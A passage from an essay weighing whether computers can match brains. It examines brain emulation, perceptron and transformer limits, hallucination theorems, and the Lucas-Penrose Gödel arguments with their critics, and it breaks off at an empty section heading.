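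Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence that a model resembles the brain it is supposed to copy. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes how a team at the University of Washington connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to turn signals from the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the simulated fly walked very much like a real one. No real fly has a worm's brain, so the trained network must have supplied what the connectome lacked. Mineault makes a similar criticism of popular demonstrations that use a fly's connectome to play video games. The creator of one admitted that it had been trained on a single music track and did not work on others.

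Brain simulation therefore gives only modest support to premise 2. Nothing in these models has required an uncomputable step, but no one has emulated even a worm faithfully enough to test the thesis rigorously. The poor state of human brain models is little evidence that computers can never do what brains do, since the known obstacles are missing data, limited memory and slow connections between processors. Computers may also match people without copying brains, as language models already do at many tasks.

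### Why behaviour cannot prove uncomputability

Suppose a woman claims she can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Researchers test her on a million programs, and she gets every one right. This wouldn't prove that she was doing something uncomputable, because some program prints those same million answers. If they tested her on a billion more, a longer program could print those answers too. Every record of human behaviour is finite, so some program could reproduce it.

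Checking her answers would be difficult too. Researchers can confirm that a program stops by running it for long enough, but they need a proof to confirm that it never stops. A computer can search through all the proofs in a given formal system, so it could eventually find every answer that researchers can confirm by a proof in that system.

A long run of correct answers could still be reasonable evidence that the woman had an unusual ability, especially if the questions were new and no program of feasible size came close to matching her. Scientists often accept general laws from finite evidence, but they would need a theory of how she did it before they could sensibly extend her record to infinitely many cases. Behaviour alone can't prove that the brain is computable either, because infinitely many uncomputable functions also agree with any finite record.

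### Machines beyond Turing machines

A convincing case would start from a physical theory in which some process is uncomputable. Mathematicians can easily describe machines that compute things no Turing machine can. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory (2025)* gives the example of a Zeno machine, which takes half a second for its first step, a quarter for its second, an eighth for its third and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in one second. It could solve the halting problem by running any program and turning on a light if the program stopped. If the light was still off after one second, the program would never stop. But the machine's steps soon become shorter than any physical process.

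Familiar equations can also have uncomputable solutions. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying the standard wave equation can begin in a computable state and reach one that no Turing machine can compute. Their example depends on arbitrarily fine detail in the starting wave, which nobody could prepare or measure, so it is not a design for a machine.

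Finding an uncomputable process in nature would not be enough by itself. *Hypercomputation* distinguishes whether the universe contains such processes from whether anyone could harness them. The universe might do uncomputable things that no device could use to answer a question. So a claimant about the brain would need evidence for each of the following:

- A well-tested theory implies that some process is uncomputable, even approximately.
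- The process takes place in living brains and survives their heat and noise.
- People use it to perform a task, so that blocking it while leaving the rest of the brain intact makes them worse at that task.
- No program can perform the task well enough by other means.

Nobody has met the first condition. Even if someone met all four, the result would apply only to computers equivalent to Turing machines. If evolution can produce an organ that uses uncomputable physics, engineers might build a machine that does too, and people would then have to decide whether to call it a computer.

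### Who has to prove what

In a dispute like this, each side tends to treat its own view as the default and demand proof from the other. It is fairer for everyone to support whatever they claim.

Someone who claims that computers can never do a task that brains do has to prove both that brains can do it and that no possible program can. Pointing out that the physical Church-Turing thesis is unproved only shows a gap in one argument that a computer could do the task. Even if the thesis is false, the exception could be some process in a distant black hole that has nothing to do with brains.

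The claim that a task is "certainly possible" for a computer also needs proof. A program that performed the task would prove it, as programs have for chess. For tasks that no program has performed, the simulation argument is only as strong as the case for the physical thesis. If "possible" means that people could build the machine, supporters of the claim must also give reasons to think that the program would run on feasible hardware and that someone could find the program.

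People who say "unknown" have the least to prove, because they need only show that neither side has a proof. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot took this position in 2012 on whether real physics permits computation beyond Turing machines. But one answer to an open question can still be much more likely than the other. P versus NP is also unsettled, yet Aaronson is 96% confident of the answer. Similarly, someone can admit that the physical thesis is unproved and still think it very likely that computers can approximate whatever neurons do, because simulation has worked so well elsewhere in physics and the brain has no known uncomputable process.

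## Proved limits of AI systems

Mathematicians have proved several limits on AI systems, and people often cite these theorems as evidence that AI can never match the brain. Whether a theorem supports that conclusion depends on which machines it covers, what it proves those machines can't guarantee, and whether people could guarantee the same thing.

### Perceptrons

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early kind of neural network, in the 1950s. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold.

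A single unit of this kind cannot compute exclusive-or, which means "one or the other but not both". Suppose the inputs are each 0 or 1, the weights are *v* and *w*, and the threshold is *t*. The unit would have to meet four conditions:

| Inputs | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1, 0 | yes | *v* > *t* |
| 0, 1 | yes | *w* > *t* |
| 1, 1 | no | *v* + *w* ≤ *t* |

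Adding the two middle conditions gives *v* + *w* > 2*t*. Since *t* is at least 0, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *v* + *w* > *t*, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training can't find any.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit adds the two inputs, subtracts 2 if the extra unit is on, and gives "yes" if the total exceeds 0.5. The four totals are 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required. *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) describes a network that learned exclusive-or from examples in 2,232 training cycles. Papert wondered whether to be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly.

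The theorems in Minsky and Papert (1969), *Perceptrons*, went much further than the exclusive-or result people often remember it for. Their perceptrons had an adjustable unit fed by a layer of fixed detectors, each of which responded to some part of a picture. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, restates their theorem about telling whether the number of black points is odd or even, which is the exclusive-or problem when the picture has only two points. To do this, a perceptron needs at least one detector that takes in the whole picture.

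Another theorem concerns whether a drawing is in one piece. One such drawing has three long horizontal lines, one above another. Near each end, a short bar joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. If one bar goes up and the other goes down, the drawing is in one piece. If both go up, the bottom line is separate from the rest, and if both go down, the top line is.

Suppose that each detector covers only a small patch, so none covers both ends. With both bars up, the drawing is in two pieces, so the perceptron's total must not exceed the threshold. Moving either bar down alone joins the pieces, so each of these moves must raise the total above the threshold. Because no detector covers both ends, moving both bars down adds the two increases together. The total is then even higher, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the drawing as one piece when it is in two.

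This proof covers every possible setting of the weights, but only for machines that combine local evidence in a single step. People do badly under similar conditions. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, pointed out in 1970 that nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, and that it is virtually impossible to tell by looking which of two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected. People have to count the dots or trace the lines. A computer can do this too. Liu describes a small program from the book that moves around a picture and stores only two locations at a time.

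Minsky and Papert wrote that they were not opposed to learning machines, "Exactly the contrary!", but they thought that fast learning required a good deal of built-in structure. They also knew that a universal computer could be made entirely of threshold units, as a passage on Quotewise shows. Papert later wrote that people had taken the book as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had shown "something much less than this".

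Their worst mistake was a guess about networks with more layers, an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". They had not proved it, and they described confirming or rejecting it as an important research problem.

A forum comment posted under the name of Minsky wrongly claims that even a multilayer network without loops cannot recognise connected drawings unless it has about as many layers as the picture has points. The writer admits to having no decent proof. A network can start with the pairs of black points that touch, then find all pairs joined by a path of up to two steps, then four, then eight. For a million points, 20 doublings are enough, and each takes two layers. The network would be enormous, but its size would grow as a fixed power of the number of points, not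 exponentially.

### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. They showed that for any continuous function with a fixed number of inputs, each within a limited range, and any margin of error above zero, there is a network with a single layer between its inputs and output that stays within that margin of the function across the whole range.

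The function *x*², for *x* between 0 and 1, shows how this works. Each unit in the middle layer has a different threshold, so the units switch on one after another as *x* increases. If each unit adds 0.02 to the output, the output rises in a staircase. With 49 units, a starting height of 0.01 and suitable thresholds, the staircase stays within 0.01 of the curve.

The theorem is about what networks can represent, and it leaves three practical problems open:

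- **Size.** The network may be too large to build. Dividing the range of each of ten inputs into 50 parts already gives about 10<sup>17</sup> combinations.
- **Range.** The network may be wildly wrong for inputs outside the chosen range.
- **Training.** A good set of weights may exist without any training method finding it. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three threshold units can fit a given set of examples.

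Supporters of AI therefore can't use the theorem to show that a network will learn to do what a brain does. Like the table of all possible conversations, it proves that a suitable system exists but not how to get one. It does refute the claim that neural networks as a class cannot represent complicated functions.

### Transformers and written steps

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process all the words of their input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A longer input increases the work in each layer but not the number of layers, so the number of successive steps stays the same.

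William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer whose internal numbers have limited precision can compute in one pass only what a network of threshold units with a fixed number of layers can compute. The number of units in that network grows as a fixed power of the input's length.

A shell game illustrates the restriction. Five cups hide balls of five different colours, and a list gives a series of swaps. A child can work out where each ball ends up by following the swaps one at a time. Complexity theorists have long conjectured that no family of threshold networks with a fixed number of layers and a feasible number of units can do this for lists of every length. It has been proved that if they are right, no transformer can do it in one pass either.

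Even if the conjecture is true, it may not matter for lists that anyone would write. A network can combine 1,000 swaps in ten rounds by combining them in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. If each round took four layers, a transformer with 100 layers could do 25 rounds, enough for 33 million swaps.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the restriction. The model can write down the order of the balls after each swap, and then needs only the latest order and the next swap to continue. In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a slightly generalised kind of transformer can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length. This theorem, too, is about what suitable weights could do, and training might not find them.

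People also need intermediate steps. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, so a judgement made in half a second can involve only about a hundred neurons in succession. Nobody can tell the result of a list of 200 swaps at a glance, but most people could work it out with a pencil.

### Hallucination theorems

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Several theorems are said to prove that nobody can ever eliminate it, but they define hallucination differently. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) summarises earlier results and adds a new one.

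Xu and colleagues counted any mismatch between a model and a computable "ground truth" function as a hallucination, so even "I don't know" is a hallucination if the question has an answer. They showed that language models cannot learn every computable function, so each model must be wrong about some ground truth function. They constructed such a function with a diagonal argument like Turing's, choosing the correct answer to each question so that it contradicts a different model's answer. There is no reason to think that real facts follow this pattern. No person knows every computable function either.

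In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a result of more practical importance about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be worked out from other facts. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of birthdays in similar new text will not have appeared in training. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things happen, will therefore produce unfamiliar birthdays about 20% of the time. Nearly all of these will be wrong, because the right dates can't be inferred from the training text.

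The theorem covers models that imitate the statistics of their training text, not systems that look birthdays up or decline to answer. A program that replies "I don't know" to every question never states a falsehood, so any proof that hallucination is unavoidable must assume the system does something else, such as answer every question or stay calibrated. People would also make mistakes if they had to state a birthday for everyone they had heard of.

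Karpowicz's own theorem concerns how a model combines knowledge from its different parts, which he treats as bidders in an auction. An ideal answer would have four properties:

1. It truthfully reports what the parts know.
2. It adds no confidence beyond what they supply.
3. It keeps every relevant part contributing.
4. It is the best answer that the available knowledge supports.

The theorem shows that no way of combining the parts can guarantee all four properties when the parts compete over a relevant fact they all hold. This obstacle does not arise when they do not compete. Karpowicz also proves related results for parts that report probabilities and for a simplified transformer, each under its own assumptions.

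Karpowicz uses "hallucination" to mean excess confidence, so a hallucinated answer can still be true. He says the results do not prove that every model or every query must fail. He gives the example of a model that knows two countries held trade talks but not how the talks ended. It could invent an agreement, deny knowing anything, or report the talks and admit that it does not know the outcome. A journalist with the same information has the same options, and readers may find the honest answer just as unsatisfying.

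Suzuki and colleagues, whom Karpowicz also cites, showed that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' theorem, because a model that gets some things wrong can still be wrong very rarely.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define these strictly:

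- A system is **accurate** if it never gives a wrong answer. It may say "don't know".
- A group of people **trust** a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has **human-level reasoning** if it can solve every case for which a human has a provably correct solution. Missing a single case disqualifies it.

The proof adapts Turing's argument about the halting problem. In the simplest version, the system, A, always gives an answer, and the task is to tell whether programs stop:

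1. Write a program, G, that asks A about G itself. If A answers "stops", G runs for ever. Otherwise, G stops.
2. If A answered "stops", it would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer.
3. So G stops.
4. People who trust A can follow these steps and prove that G stops, but A can never say so.

As with Turing's halting tester, training a new version of A to handle G doesn't help. The result also extends to planning, to finding routes through networks, and to systems that give roughly calibrated probabilities.

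The theorem is correct, but the same argument applies to people. Suppose a program asks a woman named Alice whether it will stop. If she types "stops", it runs for ever, and otherwise it stops. If Alice never makes mistakes, she can't type "stops", so the program stops. Her friends can say so, but she can't give the program that answer, although there is nothing wrong with her reasoning. Similarly, a second AI system that assumed A was accurate could prove that G stops. The theorem shows that outsiders who trust a reasoner can correctly give an answer that the reasoner can't, and either of them could be a person or a machine.

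Panigrahy and Sharan's conclusion is about AI systems that are both accurate and trusted. They write that they do not aim to show a separation between "any AI system and human reasoning", and they distinguish their result from the arguments of Lucas and Penrose. People don't meet the required standard of accuracy, and no one person can solve every problem that other people can.

The theorem also has a version with a time limit, in which A must say whether a program stops within *T* steps. For a suitable program, an accurate A that runs for less than about *T* steps has to answer "don't know", while people who trust A need only a short proof to find the answer. The question is computable, because running the program for *T* steps answers it, so this limit disappears if A has more time.

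### Finite syntactic systems

Buono makes a broader claim in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, a draft from September 2026. He defines a finite syntactic system as a finite set of symbols, starting statements and rules for rewriting them. He argues that any such system that is consistent and expressive enough has at least one theorem about its own limits that it cannot produce unaided.

Buono describes a language model as a huge rewriting table that maps each text to the same text plus the most likely next word. He concedes that practical language models are probably not expressive enough for the theorem to apply to them directly, so he applies it to a model combined with a proof checker such as Lean. Some statements cannot be proved or disproved by a fixed set of rules, but a human mathematician who has to use the same checker faces the same limit. Buono accepts that the limit "is not unique to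 LLMs".

Buono also wrongly says in the draft that a program can decide whether any given statement is derivable, because it can list all the derivations. Rewriting rules can imitate any program, so a method that always decided derivability would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The mistake does not remove the limit, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem already proves one of this general kind. But the draft adds little to the case that computers are worse off than people.

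### Worst cases and typical cases

Many of these theorems are worst-case results, showing that a system must fail on some input. The proof often constructs that input to make the system fail. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system subject to their theorem could still solve a vast number of interesting cases.

Zhang gives the example of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. No program can calculate it for every piece of data. Compression software still works because it only has to find a shorter description, not the shortest one.

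The simplex method, which companies use to plan production and shipping, shows how far typical performance can differ from the worst case. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which a standard version of the method takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for *n* variables. With 50 variables, that is more than 10<sup>15</sup> steps. Companies kept using the method because the number of steps their own problems took was usually a small multiple of the number of constraints.

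A proof that a system fails in typical cases has to specify how often different inputs occur and show that failures are common among them. Guerzhoy names the gap between worst-case and average-case results as one of the main reasons formal versions of sceptical arguments remain far from proof. Nobody has a precise description of the typical inputs for conversation or scientific research, and a proof about either would also have to show that people succeed on inputs where every computer fails.

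Rare failures can still matter a great deal when an opponent chooses the inputs. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games of go against a program that was normally far stronger than any human player. He used a strategy that other researchers had found by training a second program to look for weaknesses. Self-referential inputs could also become important. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that they may arise naturally as AI systems become more general. A company might well ask an AI system to check software that calls the same system.

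## The argument from Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, apply to every program that proves statements about whole numbers. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used them to argue that human mathematicians can do something no program can. Their argument is the best-known attempt to prove an impossibility claim, and it has the right form because it concerns an infinite family of questions and relies on a theorem about all programs. It is difficult, however, to show that people are free of the limit the theorem places on programs.

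### The two theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which theorems follow mechanically. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe how to add and multiply whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. It is complete if it can prove or disprove every statement in its language. Euclidean geometry has a complete set of axioms, as Koellner (2018) notes in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, but Gödel showed that arithmetic does not:

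- **First theorem.** If a formal system is consistent and can do basic arithmetic, there is a statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove.
- **Second theorem.** Such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

To prove the first theorem for a system F, Gödel constructed a statement that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. Arithmetic is about numbers, so he first turned formulas into numbers. If the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the symbol = has the code 2, the formula 0 = 0 has the codes 1, 2 and 1. Raising the first three primes to those powers gives 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> × 5<sup>1</sup> = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it has a number too. Because checking a proof is mechanical, "this number codes a proof of that formula" is a statement of arithmetic, like "this number divides that one" but far longer.

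The next step is to make a statement refer to itself. Consider this formula, which has a blank in it:

*Take formula number ___ and write its own number in its blank. F cannot prove the result.*

This formula has a number as well. Call it 5,000, though the real one would be enormous. Writing 5,000 in the blank gives the Gödel sentence, G:

*Take formula number 5,000 and write its own number in its blank. F cannot prove the result.*

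Anyone who follows the instruction ends up with G itself, so G is true exactly when F cannot prove G.

If F did prove G, the proof would have a number, and F could confirm by arithmetic that this number codes a proof of G. F would then have proved that G is provable, which contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G, and so G is true. (To show that F cannot disprove G either, Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption. J. Barkley Rosser later removed it by using a different sentence.)

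The second theorem follows quickly. The last paragraph showed that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this implication. If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

G, the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic, can be proved in a stronger system. Second-order arithmetic, which also covers sets of numbers, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and G follows from that. But second-order arithmetic has its own Gödel sentence, which third-order arithmetic proves, and so on without end.

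### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded from these theorems that no machine can do everything a mind can do. Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It goes like this:

1. Suppose that the mathematical statements I can prove are exactly those that some formal system F can prove.
2. I can see that F is sound.
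3. A sound system is consistent, so I can see that F's Gödel sentence is true.
4. F cannot prove that sentence.
5. So I can prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.
6. The same reasoning applies to every formal system, so no program matches me.

Turing had already considered a version of this argument in 1950. He replied that a person who finds a question one machine can't answer correctly has scored only a "petty triumph", since another machine might answer it correctly. Lucas answered that he wasn't claiming that minds are superior to machines, only that no single machine is the same as a mind. He described a game in which his opponent produces a machine and he finds its Gödel sentence. If the opponent adds that sentence to the machine's axioms, the new machine has a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences automatically has one of its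 own, because the rule for adding them is part of its program.

Lucas was right that no such repair escapes the theorem. But to win each round he has to know that the machine is consistent, and Gödel's theorem does not establish that.

### Can people see that F is sound?

Aaronson points out in *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5* that a Gödel sentence for F is equivalent to the statement that F is consistent, and that any reasonable F can prove this equivalence. So a person who claims to "see" that the sentence is true is claiming to see that F is consistent. Few mathematicians would object to that claim for Peano arithmetic, but it is bolder for the strongest systems of set theory. Mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell told him in 1902 that it contained a contradiction.

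Nobody knows whether some formal systems are consistent. Suppose F is Peano arithmetic with Goldbach's conjecture added as an axiom. If the conjecture is false, some even number is an exception, Peano arithmetic can verify this, and F is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, all of F's axioms are true and F is consistent. So finding out whether F is consistent means settling Goldbach's conjecture. Koellner made this point with the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when he wrote. The same construction works for the statement that any given program never stops, so a person who could recognise every consistent system could solve the halting problem. Koellner objects that Lucas and Penrose cannot assume such an ability, because that would assume their conclusion.

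Without that ability, a person can prove only that if F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. F can prove this too, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 in reply to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

Lucas might reply that he only needs to judge F, the system that supposedly describes him. If he knows that he is sound and that F matches him, he can conclude that F is sound. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds it implausible that people could know which system matches them. They cannot tell by introspection. They might learn it from a brain scan, but that information would come from outside F, and people can use outside information to learn that F is consistent without creating a contradiction. The argument requires them to discover that F is consistent using only the abilities that F is supposed to capture.

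Armstrong and his co-authors, who examined Lucas's argument as a prediction about AI, argue that whoever says that only humans can do something must show it. Lucas showed that F has a limit, but assumed that people do not have a similar one. Daryl McCullough, one of Penrose's critics, tested this assumption with the sentence "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." Penrose cannot hold this belief without being wrong, but everyone else can, just as Alice's friends could say that the program would stop, although she could not say so herself.

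Penrose (1996), replying to his critics, called sentences like McCullough's a travesty of his argument. He was writing about methods of proof that all mathematicians share, not about his own mind, and he thought the sentences too much like the paradox "This sentence is false". Aaronson explains how McCullough's sentence differs from Gödel's. We know exactly how a given program works, so we can translate "the program outputs this" into arithmetic, but nobody can yet do so for "Penrose believes this". That difference reflects how little we know about brains. If a brain's workings are computable, someone who knew them in enough detail could write the arithmetical version.

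### Penrose's case against an unknowable algorithm

Penrose put his conclusion more carefully than Lucas did. He argued that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm to find out what is true, and Chalmers accepts this. But people might still be running a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound, and Penrose needed to rule that out. He gave several reasons for finding this possibility very hard to believe, but he never claimed that it was logically impossible.

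One is that mathematicians understand what they are doing. They accept a theorem after breaking its proof into steps until each is obvious, not because they are following some unfathomable rule. He argued that F must therefore consist of axioms that people can see are true and rules that they can see are valid, so they can see that F is sound.

Chalmers replies that a program matching a mathematician might be a simulation of a whole brain, which processes a statement and outputs "yes" or "no", and might look nothing like a list of axioms. A theorem of logic guarantees that some set of axioms and rules gives the same results, but those rules might be as complicated as the brain. A mathematician can find each step of a proof obvious without knowing how the brain makes that judgement, just as people recognise their friends without knowing how they do it.

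Penrose also asked where such an algorithm could have come from. It would have to handle mathematical questions that the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle, and answering those questions was of no use to our remote ancestors. He thought natural selection had favoured a general ability to understand, which later turned out to work for mathematics. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the general ability is non-computable. Natural selection did not favour the ability to read or play chess either, and a learning program can also acquire skills its designers did not have in mind.

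In his most interesting reply, Penrose imagined engineers building robot mathematicians using neural networks, simulated evolution and random inputs. The robots might be too complicated for anyone to understand, but the engineers would know the procedures that produced them. Penrose argued that one could in principle use those procedures to construct a formal system containing everything the robots would ever firmly assert. The robots could study the same procedures, and the Gödel argument would then apply to them.

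This avoids the complexity of the finished robot but doesn't settle whether the robot is sound. The developers of a language model know how they trained it and have all the numbers that training produced, but they still can't tell from these whether everything the model firmly asserts is true. A robot that studied its own training would face the same problem.

### Mistakes, human and mechanical

Gödel's theorems apply only to consistent systems. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own Gödel sentence. Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines.

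Lucas admitted that people contradict themselves but denied that they are like inconsistent systems, because they do not go on to accept every statement. He argued that people treat a contradiction as a mistake and correct it, whereas a machine built on an inconsistent system would assert both halves. The history of mathematics supports him. When Russell found the contradiction in Frege's system, mathematicians looked for better axioms instead of accepting everything that followed from it.

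A program can correct its mistakes too. Lucas considered a proposal by the logician Hartley Rogers for a machine that adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. He replied that the machine still follows definite rules, so Gödel's method would produce a truth that the machine could not assert. His reply is hasty, because the theorem is about statements a system proves once and for all, and this machine can drop statements it has adopted.

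A program can eventually give the right answer about whether any other program stops. It first answers "runs for ever", then runs the other program and changes its answer if that program stops, so it changes each answer at most once. This does not contradict Turing's proof, because the program has no way to determine whether an answer of "runs for ever" will change. Computability theory rules out a method that always gives a guaranteed final answer, but people do not have one either.

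Turing made the general point in a 1947 lecture, well before Lucas. He said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, and that several theorems show almost exactly this, but that they do not limit the intelligence of a machine allowed to make mistakes. People who compare a fallible mathematician with an infallible program hold the two to different standards.

In reply, Penrose accepted that mathematicians make mistakes and that some last for years, like Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem. But he argued that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, because there is an ideal standard of proof and they can usually tell, with enough time, whether an argument meets it. His claim was about this ideal, and he asked how mathematicians could strive for a non-computable ideal, and come close to it, if they were merely computational. He also warned that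 if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all the science that depends on it would collapse.

The simple self-correcting program is an answer to his question about striving, because it gets closer and closer to the full list of programs that never stop, even though that list is uncomputable. As for the warning, science depends on mathematics being reliable, but not on anyone having certified every method mathematicians might ever use. Physicists could keep using calculus if someone found a contradiction in an exotic axiom about infinite sets.

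Chalmers is willing to grant that people reason soundly apart from occasional slips, but he objects that this doesn't mean they know they are sound. He doesn't base his argument on human error because he thinks that would concede too much, by suggesting that people recognise Gödel sentences only because their reasoning is unsound.

### Gödel's disjunction

In a lecture in 1951, Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorems. Either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could ever settle. He allowed that both might be true. He was writing about an idealised mind, with unlimited time and memory, that proves only true statements. The reasoning has four steps:

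1. Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly the mathematical statements that the idealised mind can prove.
2. The mind proves only truths, so F is sound.
3. By the first incompleteness theorem, there is a true statement that F can neither prove nor disprove.
4. Since the mind can prove only what F can, it cannot settle that statement either.

If the mind is equivalent to a machine, there are some problems that people can never solve. Gödel added that these would include questions about whether particular equations have whole-number solutions.

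Lucas claimed to have proved that the mind surpasses every machine. Gödel believed this too, and that human reason could settle every mathematical question, but he did not think he had proved either. He said that a finite rule might produce all the axioms that people find evident. If so, people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything the rule produced was correct. Paul Benacerraf raised the same possibility in a 1967 reply to Lucas.

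Koellner shows how much depends on this distinction. He describes a formal theory of truth and provability that includes every assumption Lucas and Penrose state in the first argument. The assumptions are generous. For example, the idealised mind knows every truth of pure logic, although most of these have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of this theory. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson worked out which claims about minds and machines are compatible with it:

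| Claim | Compatible with the theory? |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine matches the idealised mind | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some Turing machine matches it | Yes (Carlson) |
| The mind knows, of one particular Turing machine, that it matches | No (Reinhardt) |

The idealised mind could know that it was a Turing machine without knowing which one, just as a person can know that one of a million lottery tickets has won without knowing which. Lucas's reasoning rules out the mind knowing which machine it is, but he concluded that it is not a machine at all. Reinhardt's result shows that no valid argument can reach that conclusion from these assumptions alone.

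Even a proof that the idealised mind surpasses every machine would not apply to real mathematicians, because some program could reproduce their finite output. Gödel wrote that the brain is "to all appearances" a finite machine. He thought that if the mind surpasses every machine, its workings cannot be reduced to those of the brain. On his view, such a proof would not show that *brains* do something computers cannot.

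### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a new argument, which Penrose regarded as the central one. He was surprised that, of the nine commentators he was answering, only Chalmers had discussed it. In outline:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F contains every method of mathematical proof open to people.
2. Those methods are sound, so F is sound. Now add the statement "I am F" to F as an extra axiom, and call the result F′. If I am F, the new axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
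3. So if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just established that *if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true*. F contains all my methods, so F can establish this too. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves its own Gödel sentence.
5. That is a contradiction, so I am not F.

This version improves on the earlier ones because F's soundness follows from the supposition together with people's trust in their own methods of proof. Nobody has to inspect F to see that it is sound, or know that F is the right system. Chalmers could find none of the earlier versions' obvious flaws in it.

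Chalmers, with help from McCullough, found a problem in the assumption that we know for certain that we are sound. His argument concerns a reasoner that is certain it is sound, meaning that everything it is certain of is true. Let S be the sentence "I am not certain of S". If the reasoner were certain of S, S would be false, and the reasoner would be certain of a falsehood. It is certain that this never happens, so it concludes that it is not certain of S. But that conclusion is S itself, so the reasoner is now certain of S, which makes S false. This contradiction arises whether or not the reasoner is a computer. Chalmers concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption for his contradiction, and should instead have rejected the assumption that we know for certain that we are sound.

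Penrose replied that a reasoner can safely trust itself if its only claims are that particular programs never stop. He imagined an oracle that always judges such claims correctly. The oracle can believe in its own soundness without contradiction, because S is not such a claim and the oracle never has to judge it. He is right about the oracle, but the fourth step of his argument uses a statement that begins "if I am F", which is about the reasoner and not just about whether some program stops. So he also needs people to be certain of their reasoning about themselves, and the restriction does not obviously make that certainty safe.

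Logicians have since tried to state the argument precisely. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, finds that it needs notions of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability. Such notions easily produce paradoxes, so he uses a system called DTK, which avoids them by treating some statements as neither true nor false. In DTK, Gödel's disjunction is provable and Penrose's argument is invalid. Neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted there, even with stronger principles about provability.

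*Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It shows that no consistent theory can express Penrose's argument in a straightforward way. His overall strategy works in one reasonable theory, but only by exploiting a pathological feature of that theory.

The argument also has defenders. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* contends that the two steps Koellner rejects are legitimate if one reads the formulas as being about arithmetic. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, go further and prove that, for any formal system F, at least one of these is true:

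- People can know a mathematical statement that F cannot prove.
- People can know a statement that is not purely mathematical and that F cannot prove.
- F can prove a mathematical statement that people cannot know.

They conclude that the mind is not a machine, but stress that this difference doesn't make the mind superior. Their theorem allows for a machine that proves mathematical statements that people can't, though people could never know that the machine was consistent. Such a machine would differ from people by doing more mathematics, so the theorem doesn't show that computers must fail at something people can do.

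### Putting the question to a computer

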